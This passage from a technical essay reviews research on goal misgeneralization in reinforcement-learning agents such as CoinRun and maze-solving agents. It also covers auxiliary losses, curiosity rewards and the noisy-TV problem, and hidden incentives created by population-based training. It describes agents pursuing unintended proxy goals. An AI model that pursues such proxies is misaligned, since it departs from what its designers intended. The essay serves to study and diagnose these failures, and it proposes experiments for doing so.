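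One could test this by training agents only on descriptions of objects, without the sentences about right and wrong choices. Lampinen and colleagues did this on their other tasks, and the agents learned the ordinary two-dimensional tasks but not harder ones in which they had to experiment to discover which property mattered. They report no such comparison for the task in which the three properties coincided.

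They did compare explanations with reconstruction, which is self-supervised, but again on the ordinary tasks. Agents with reconstruction but no explanations did poorly, while those with explanations but no reconstruction did well. Irrelevant explanations, drawn at random from those possible in any room, also brought no benefit. The benefit therefore depended on what the agents predicted, not just on having more to predict.

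The agents in the experiment on goals were probably also trained with the reconstruction loss, since Lampinen and colleagues state that all their two-dimensional agents had it and the task was a variant of the two-dimensional set-up. If so, the agents trained without explanations preferred colour even though this loss was training them to reproduce every object's shape and texture. Lampinen and colleagues switched reconstruction off only on the ordinary tasks, so we don't know whether it strengthened the preference for colour, weakened it or had no effect.

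Reconstruction could have strengthened it. The four objects cover 4 of the image's 121 tiles, or about 3 per cent of its pixels. Getting an object's colour wrong affects all of its coloured pixels, whereas getting its texture wrong affects only some of them. The loss therefore favours encoding colour over texture, as in the earlier example of the small white ball. Even an encoder that keeps every texture need not represent that one of them is unique, so the policy head would still have to compute that.

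### Having a feature and pursuing it

A feature is available if the agent's network encodes it in a form that the policy could use. The agent pursues the feature if changes in it redirect the agent's behaviour. For example, an agent can't pursue a coin that its network doesn't encode, but it may encode the coin and still ignore it.

The CoinRun agents may not have encoded the coin. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent ask for help from an expert trained with randomly placed coins. To find out how well any rule for asking could work, they trained two controllers directly on the test levels. Each controller decided at every step whether the agent or the expert would act. One received the game image, and the other the features from the second-to-last layer of the agent's policy.

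| Controller's input | Help requests with the coin present | Help requests with the coin absent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Game image | 11.4% | 0% |
| Agent's features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The controller that received the image asked for help when the coin appeared in the middle of the level. The controller that received the features asked for help near ledges, where the test levels often had coins, whether or not a coin was there. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state appears not to represent the coin.

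This evidence is indirect. Asking near ledges worked very well, so training may have given the controller little pressure to use a weaker coin signal. A layer so close to the output may also lack information that earlier layers contain. In the original CoinRun experiment, agents missed the moved coin less often than they would have missed an invisible one, which gives some further reason for doubt. Training a decoder to locate the coin from each layer would be a more direct test.

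If the features don't represent the coin, an auxiliary loss could help by adding it, but the CoinRun agents show why this might not change the goal. Their policy and value heads used the same convolutional features and still learned different proxies. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall, whether or not a coin was visible. The policy kept moving right after passing through the wall, although the critic's estimate was highest just before it. The same features were thus compatible with at least two behavioural objectives, neither of them intended.

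Editing features gives better evidence of which goal an agent pursues than decoding them, because a decoder can locate a goal in the features without showing that the policy acts on them. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) identified channels in an agent's network that tracked the position of a piece of cheese. Raising the activation in these channels at a chosen location made the agent more likely to go there. The average score for how probable the path to that location was came to 0.647 when one channel was edited and 0.695 when all the identified channels were. Moving the cheese itself worked better, so the agent must also have used cheese signals that the researchers had not found.

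In some planning systems, any feature the network encodes becomes part of the goal. *Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) studies a planner that compares predicted features with those of a goal image. Its auxiliary loss trains linear heads to read the quantities that decide success from both the encoder's features and the predicted ones. The system discards the heads before planning, but the planner compares all the features, so these quantities now affect its choices. The loss is supervised rather than self-supervised, and the paper doesn't test goals that coincide in training but differ in new situations. An actor-critic agent has no such built-in comparison, so its policy head has to learn from reward which features to use.

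Armstrong and colleagues redirected a CoinRun agent by changing the reward it trained on. They recorded images, without rewards, from 50 levels in which the coin had been moved. Their algorithm compared these with training images and produced two possible reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. After a human chose the coin reward, further training on it raised the success rate from 59.1 to 71.7 per cent. Training on the average of the two rewards, without human help, gave a success rate of 65.4 per cent. Images without reward labels can therefore help to separate two goals, although here they affected the agent through a new reward. The algorithm is proprietary and some of the researchers work for the company that owns it, so the result needs independent replication.

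Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, trained maze agents with the cheese in or near the upper right corner. They then had a language model compare pairs of paths from mazes with the cheese anywhere, and turned its preferences into a new reward for the rest of training. They varied the size of the region that could contain the cheese during the agents' training, and the new reward improved test returns at seven of the sizes. It didn't help when the cheese was always in the same corner, which made going to the cheese indistinguishable from going to the corner during training. Lampinen and colleagues' explanations, used as auxiliary targets, worked under this kind of ambiguity. An informative auxiliary target can therefore sometimes help where a new reward doesn't, although the two tasks are too different for a direct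 comparison.

### The experiment that is missing

A limited search up to October 2026 found no experiment that tested whether a self-supervised loss that makes the coin decodable from a CoinRun agent's features also makes the agent pursue the coin. The closest studies use supervised targets, alter the reward, change the training levels, or examine features without comparing auxiliary losses.

Adding reconstruction without changing the original training levels would be a poor test. The coin always lies beside the end wall in those levels, so a decoder can learn to draw a coin wherever the features indicate that wall. The encoder could reach a low loss without representing the coin separately, and its features might still omit a coin that has been moved. Losses that predict future features have the same weakness, because the wall predicts the end of the episode as well as the coin does.

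A better test would compute the auxiliary loss partly on images with the coin in other places, while computing the reinforcement-learning loss only on the original levels. This would encourage the agent to encode the coin's position without giving it any reward information about moved coins. A control group could use the same auxiliary head and images, with a stop-gradient to prevent the auxiliary loss from changing the encoder. If both groups earned the same return in training, but the coin's position could be decoded only from the first group's representations, their behaviour on the test levels would show whether encoding the position was enough to change the goal.

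An auxiliary loss that makes the coin easier to recognize may well not lead a CoinRun agent to pursue it. In Lampinen and colleagues' task, every candidate goal required the agent to compare objects, so a better texture signal could compete with the colour signal. In CoinRun, the agent can earn full reward in training by moving right, which takes almost no perception and doesn't require recognizing anything at the end of the level.

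The test would also have to allow for changes in skill. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a model of how the world changes and a model of reward. If the reward model is systematically wrong, improving the world model can increase goal misgeneralization, because the agent plans more competently towards the wrong goal. A predictive auxiliary loss could have a similar effect in CoinRun. An agent that would have died at the first pit without the loss might reach the end of the level without collecting the coin, which would count as more goal misgeneralization even though its behavioural objective was the same. Experimenters could reduce this problem by using flat levels without enemies, starting the agent in the middle and placing the coin on its left.

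## When a prediction error becomes part of what the agent seeks

Lampinen and colleagues' explanation loss changed which odd object their agents chose, but it did not reward the agents for making the explanations easier to predict. Under the separation premise, no auxiliary output chooses actions or enters the reward, so training gives the agent no reason to act for the sake of the auxiliary target. That conclusion depends on how ordinary training computes gradients. In some designs that compute them differently, or add the auxiliary quantity to the reward, agents do seek that quantity.

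### The direct term and the choice term

Call the sequence of observations and actions in one episode a trajectory, τ, with probability p(τ) under the current policy and auxiliary loss ℓ(τ). Applying the product rule to the expected loss, Σ_τ p(τ)·ℓ(τ), gives the same two-term gradient as for single observations:

∇E[ℓ] = E[∇ℓ(τ)] + E[ℓ(τ)·∇log p(τ)]

Steps on the direct term, E[∇ℓ], improve the predictions, and steps on the choice term, E[ℓ·∇log p], make trajectories with a low loss more probable. The environment's contribution to p(τ) doesn't depend on the weights, so only the action probabilities remain:

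∇log p(τ) = Σ_t ∇log π(a_t | h_t)

where h_t is everything the agent has observed up to step t. The choice term therefore has the same form as the standard policy gradient, which Jaderberg and colleagues write as the average of ∇log π(a|s) times the advantage. Reducing the loss through the choice term amounts to training the policy with −ℓ as its reward.

Ordinary training computes only the direct term, because it treats the collected data as fixed. When an agent learns from imagined futures, however, the policy's actions may feed into a learned, differentiable model. If the loss applies to that model's output, gradients can reach the policy unless a stop-gradient blocks them.

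The direct term can still shift the action probabilities through the shared encoder, but the size and direction of that shift don't depend on whether the new actions lead to places where prediction is easier.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose an agent chooses between a quiet room and a room with a screen that shows random noise. It enters the quiet room with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). After some training, the prediction loss is 0.1 in the quiet room and 0.9 in the noisy one, where no model could predict the screen. The noisy room also gives 0.3 more task reward. At p = 0.5, the slope of the expected return with respect to θ is a quarter of the quiet room's return minus the noisy room's return, or (quiet − noisy)/4.

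| Reward used in training | Return in quiet room | Return in noisy room | Slope | Preference moves towards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task reward only, with ℓ as an auxiliary loss | 0 | 0.3 | −0.075 | Noisy room |
| Task reward − ℓ | −0.1 | −0.6 | +0.125 | Quiet room |
| Task reward + ℓ | 0.1 | 1.2 | −0.275 | Noisy room, faster |

If the designer adds −λℓ to the reward, the agent gives up task reward for predictability once 0.8λ exceeds 0.3, which means λ > 0.375. An auxiliary loss has no such threshold, because λ doesn't change the reward in either room. A very large λ might still degrade the features so badly that the agent can't tell the rooms apart.

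### Curiosity rewards and the noisy screen

The last row of the table is a curiosity reward, which pays the agent for reaching situations it predicts badly. Designers use it to make agents explore when task reward is rare. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, built a version called the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM). An encoder φ learns features by inverse dynamics, and a forward model f predicts the next features from the current ones and the action. The curiosity reward is the forward model's error:

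r_curiosity = (η/2)·‖f(φ(s_t), a_t) − φ(s_{t+1})‖²

where η sets the scale. The overall objective contains this squared error twice, with opposite signs. Training changes the forward model's weights to reduce the error and the policy's weights to collect more of it. The policy has its own encoder, so ICM affects behaviour only through the reward, whereas UNREAL's pixel control affects it only through the features.

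Pathak and colleagues tested ICM in a first-person maze of nine rooms, where the only reward was 1 for finding a vest. When agents started 270 steps from the vest, plain A3C never learned the task, while A3C with ICM reached a perfect score. From 350 steps away, agents with ICM did so in 66 per cent of runs, which probably means two runs out of three. No agent reached the goal when the researchers replaced the curiosity reward with random numbers, so the benefit came from the content of the reward rather than the noise it added to training.

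Agents that Pathak and colleagues trained on curiosity alone in Super Mario Bros crossed more than 30 per cent of the first level and learned to kill or dodge enemies, perhaps because dying early would have limited them to scenes they could already predict. Without further training, these agents covered an average distance of 319 on the third level, but after 1.5 million iterations of curiosity training there, they covered only 97.5. They could not get past a difficult point and could already predict much of what came before it, so they received almost no reward and their policy deteriorated.

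Prediction error is high where the agent still has something to learn, but also where outcomes are too random to predict. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, point out that when transitions are random, the expected reward equals the entropy of the transition, a measure of its randomness, even if the agent's model is perfect. The agent then seeks out the most random transitions it can find. This is known as the noisy-TV problem, and *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces it to Schmidhuber's work in 1991. Schmidhuber's remedy was to reward the fall in prediction error over time. In the two-room example, the error in the quiet room might fall from 0.9 to 0.1 while the error in the noisy room stays at 0.9, so the agent would be rewarded only in the quiet room. Pathak and colleagues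 thought this sensible but knew of no practical way to measure learning progress.

ICM's features offer partial protection because inverse dynamics lets the encoder leave out whatever the agent doesn't control. This was dangerous in the example of the car at the stoplight, but it helps when the uncontrolled part is noise. Pathak and colleagues replaced 40 per cent of the image with white noise in the maze with the 270-step start. ICM still reached a perfect score, while a variant that predicted pixels did much worse than it had without the noise.

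An encoder trained on inverse dynamics can ignore noise that the agent doesn't control, but this protection can fail when the agent's own actions set off the noise. Burda and colleagues added a TV to a nine-room maze, along with an action that changed the channel at random. The encoder can infer that action only by representing something about the screen, so it can no longer ignore the TV. Agents with a curiosity reward typically learned to reach the goal every time when there was no TV. Adding the TV slowed their learning drastically, although some eventually reached the goal consistently. The comparison measures reward at the goal, not time spent at the TV, so it is only indirect evidence of what the agents sought.

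*Beyond Surprise* (2023) tested an agent that carries a TV through a maze and can watch it at any step. The experiment used random network distillation (RND), which gives the agent a curiosity reward equal to the error in predicting the output of a fixed, randomly initialised network. Among the situations sampled from an episode, watching TV earned the highest curiosity reward, both with plain RND and with a modified version meant to resist noise. PPO without a curiosity reward was not susceptible to this trap, and only the modified version outperformed it. RND's predictor normally shares no weights with the policy, so the TV must attract the agent through the reward.

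Burda and colleagues did not observe the noisy-TV problem in ordinary games. They trained agents on prediction error alone in 48 Atari games, and those using inverse-dynamics features collected more game reward than a random agent in 75 per cent of them. In Breakout, hitting more bricks produces more complicated patterns, so an agent that seeks surprise also scores points. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers tend to make players encounter new things as they progress. If an agent is trained on both game reward and prediction error, a high score in such a game is therefore not enough to tell which it is pursuing. Adding a TV separates the source of surprise from the source of points, much as moving the coin in CoinRun separated the coin from the end of the level.

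### One loss that trains features and pays a reward

When the reward is an error in predicting features, any loss that shapes those features also changes what the agent is rewarded for. *Latent World Models For Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2020) uses this to handle noisy screens. Its feature loss pulls the representations of neighbouring frames together. The paper argues that the features of random TV images will therefore converge to their average, which a model can easily predict, so the TV will stop producing reward. This is a theoretical argument, not a measurement. It implies that a purely representational loss can remove a curious agent's goal without changing the reward formula.

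*BYOL-Explore* (Guo, Thakoor and colleagues, 2022) uses a single loss both to train the representation and to reward curiosity. The network predicts the features of future observations several steps ahead, and a slowly updated copy of the encoder supplies the targets, as in self-prediction. The loss is the squared distance between predicted and actual features after scaling both to length 1. The curiosity reward for reaching an observation is the sum of the errors in all earlier predictions of it, divided by a running estimate of the reward's standard deviation. In the main version, the agent then subtracts the running mean and sets negative results to zero. If the scaled errors are 0.4, 0.9 and 2.3 and the mean is 1.0, the rewards are 0, 0 and 1.3, so the agent concentrates on what it currently predicts worst.

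Guo and colleagues tested this on the ten Atari games where exploration is hardest and on DM-HARD-8, eight 3D tasks that require long sequences of interactions with objects. On DM-HARD-8, a single agent trained on all the tasks performed strongly on five and beat humans on four. Agents with ICM or RND did not get a positive score on most of the tasks. On Atari, the standard version scored near or above human level in all ten games, and a version trained on longer sequences exceeded human level in every game. In a separate run without any game reward, the agent explored more than 20 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge on average, compared with 17 in the best published RND result.

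In one of their Atari comparisons, Guo and colleagues partly separated the two uses of the loss by giving the policy and the prediction model separate networks, so the loss could affect the policy only through the reward. This version still outperformed ICM, RND and an agent without curiosity, so the gain did not require shared features. Their comparisons don't include the reverse case, in which the loss trains the shared encoder but is not used as a reward. Testing that agent would show how much of the exploration an ordinary auxiliary loss could have produced.

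Another comparison suggests that the prediction targets determine what kind of novelty an agent seeks. Guo and colleagues replaced the learned targets with the outputs of a fixed random encoder. This agent did much worse overall but reached the maximum score on Navigate Cubes, a task that mostly requires moving around. It failed on tasks that require handling objects and using tools. RND, which also predicts random features, showed the same pattern. Guo and colleagues argue that errors in predicting random features encourage agents to explore space but not to experiment with objects.

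The paper limits its conclusion to tasks with "fairly deterministic dynamics" and leaves highly random environments, such as the game NetHack, to future work. Using one loss for both features and reward therefore doesn't solve the noisy-TV problem in general.

### Auxiliary policies that control the agent

An auxiliary quantity can also steer behaviour if the agent acts on the policies trained to maximise it. UNREAL learns hundreds of pixel-changing policies but never uses them to act, though Jaderberg and colleagues mention doing so as a possible direction for later research. In 2017, the hierarchical feature-control agent used such targets as instructions. *Learning and Exploiting Multiple Subgoals for Fast Exploration in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Xing, 2019) describes and extends that design.

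A high-level policy, the manager, selects one of 36 patches of the image, each 14 by 14 pixels. A low-level policy, the worker, chooses the actions and receives a reward for changing that patch:

r_patch = η·(squared change inside the patch) / (squared change in the whole image)

If the squared change is 600 inside the patch and 1,000 in the whole image, the reward is 0.6η. A flicker that affects the whole image equally would yield only η/36, so dividing by the whole-image change removes much of the agent's incentive to seek widespread noise. A flickering object that fits inside the selected patch would still yield a high reward.

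In Xing's agent, the worker has three targets at once: a patch of pixels, a feature map in the network and a direction of movement. The worker's reward combines rewards for these targets with the game reward, while the manager learns from the game reward alone. The worker therefore has a direct incentive to change pixels, and the manager to select changes that lead to points.

In Alien, Xing's agent scored nearly twice as much as the feature-control agent after the same number of steps. In Montezuma's Revenge, it needed less training to reach the same maximum score as other hierarchical agents, but in Frostbite it did no better than the feature-control agent. These scores, averaged over the top five agents, are evidence that the extra targets can speed up learning, but we can't tell from them whether the worker ever gave up points to change pixels.

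Scheduled Auxiliary Control, the method introduced in *Learning by Playing* (Riedmiller, Hafner and colleagues, 2018), trains one policy on the task reward and separate policies on simple auxiliary rewards, such as those for touching or moving an object. A scheduler switches control between these policies during an episode, and each policy learns off-policy from all the data. Simulated robot arms learned to stack blocks this way from sparse rewards. The task policy never receives an auxiliary reward, so training gives it no direct incentive to touch objects for their own sake. But the auxiliary policies generate much of the data it learns from, so they can still affect which solution it learns.

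### A cost on unpredictability

A designer can also include the choice term with its original sign, so that the agent seeks out what it predicts well. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *Robust Predictable Control*, did this to obtain policies that need little information from their observations. Their reward is, in simplified notation,

r − λ·[log p(z_{t+1} | o_{t+1}) − log m(z_{t+1} | z_t, a_t)]

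Here p is the probability that the encoder assigns to the next features z_{t+1} after processing the new observation, and m is the probability that a model assigned to them beforehand. The penalty is high when the observation adds a lot to what the model had predicted. If m is 1/8 and p is 1/2, the observation added log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

Suppose one route gives a task reward of 10 and requires 10 bits of new information, while another gives 11 and requires 40 bits. With a penalty of λ = 0.1 per bit, the routes are worth 9 and 7, so the agent takes the more predictable route despite its lower task reward. With an ordinary prediction loss, the network would learn to predict both routes as well as it could, and the second would still have the higher reward.

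Eysenbach and colleagues report that their policies earned up to five times the reward of those trained with a standard information bottleneck, which limits how much information the policy uses at each step but doesn't reward it for reaching predictable situations. Their policies were also more robust to disturbances. Seeking predictability can thus be useful, but it is an objective the designer added, and λ sets its weight relative to task reward.

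### Selection among agents

The choice term can still affect training even when it is left out of the gradient. Many projects use population-based training, which repeatedly replaces the worst agents in a population with copies of the best. If the selection score includes the auxiliary loss on each agent's own data, agents that happen to spend time in predictable places score better and are copied more often.

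In a hypothetical group of 20 agents that earn the same task reward, ten prefer the quiet room and ten prefer the noisy one. In each round, the designer removes the five agents with the highest total loss and copies the five with the lowest. After one round, 15 agents prefer the quiet room, and after two rounds all 20 do. Selection had the effect that the choice term would have had, even though no gradient step rewarded any agent for its choice of room.

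Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied this kind of effect in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's input data caused by its own outputs. In one test, agents could give up reward now to get more at the next step, but their training algorithm counted only the immediate reward and so gave them no reason to. When the researchers added population-based training, agents could learn to make this sacrifice because selection compared their performance over longer periods. As one remedy, the researchers propose to keep moving learners between environments so that a learner doesn't benefit from changes it caused.

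Their tests did not involve an auxiliary loss on a shared encoder, so extending the result to such losses is an inference. Whether it holds depends on the score used to select agents. Selecting them by prediction loss on their own experience creates an incentive for predictability, but selecting them by task return alone, as Jaderberg and colleagues did when they averaged their best UNREAL runs, creates no separate incentive of that kind. Designers could avoid the problem by measuring every agent's prediction loss on the same fixed set of observations, since an agent's choice of room would then not affect its score.

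### Whether ordinary auxiliary losses attract agents to particular states

*Dealing with Sparse Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* suggests that a heavily weighted pixel-control loss could draw an agent to random-looking states. The loss could do this only by changing the features that the policy head uses. Large pixel changes give the auxiliary head large values to predict, and a squared-error loss with a high weight could make the encoder emphasise whatever produces them. The policy head might then respond to a flickering screen as it had learned to respond to something rewarding, but it could as easily make the agent avoid the screen.

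An observation in the thesis seems to support the suggestion. In Montezuma's Revenge, trained agents with pixel control first collected all the points they could, then spent the rest of the episode moving back and forth between two rooms. Agents with RND wandered through the surrounding rooms instead. The thesis attributes the back-and-forth movement to the fact that room transitions change many pixels at once.

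This is weak evidence of pursuit. The thesis reports no count of room changes and used three training runs per agent. It also kept the pixel-control weight at 1, so it can't show whether a larger weight would have strengthened the habit. The agents with RND also received a curiosity reward and learned by PPO, while the agent that had only auxiliary losses learned by A2C. Plain A2C did not learn the game, so it offers no matched comparison. The changes from moving between two familiar rooms also don't look random, since the agent could learn to predict them.

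A simpler explanation is that once the agents had collected every reward they could reach, the task reward no longer favored any action over another. The agents would then act on habits formed while collecting points, which could produce a loop between two rooms. The flickering-screen test described earlier, with its stop-gradient control, would be more informative if researchers ran it at several values of λ_PC. The results would support the thesis's suggestion if only the agents without a stop-gradient approached the screen, and if they did so more often as λ_PC rose.

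In their survey, Echchahed and Castro make the broader claim that auxiliary tasks can promote exploration by guiding agents towards states with more informative signals for those tasks. They cite no experiment for it. Taken literally, the claim describes the choice term with its sign reversed. A curiosity reward supplies that reversed term, but an ordinary auxiliary loss doesn't. An informative state produces a large gradient when the agent visits it, but that gradient doesn't train the agent to return.

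The claim could still be true in a weaker sense. Better features can help an agent get through doors or learn a route, so that it reaches places it would otherwise have missed, including some where the auxiliary head predicts observations badly. The experiment in which agents learned to predict a written description of their state is consistent with this, since those agents completed tasks at which plain PPO failed. But it did not test whether they favoured informative states over others that were equally easy to reach.

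Experimenters could test for such a preference by training matched agents with and without the auxiliary loss, then using one fixed predictor to score the states both groups visit. The environment would need side rooms that are equally easy to reach and give the same task reward, some with learnable patterns and others with plain walls or pure noise. A third group, trained with a curiosity reward, would show whether the rooms can attract an agent. If the agents with only an auxiliary loss visited the patterned rooms no more often than the agents without it, better features would be enough to explain any wider exploration elsewhere.
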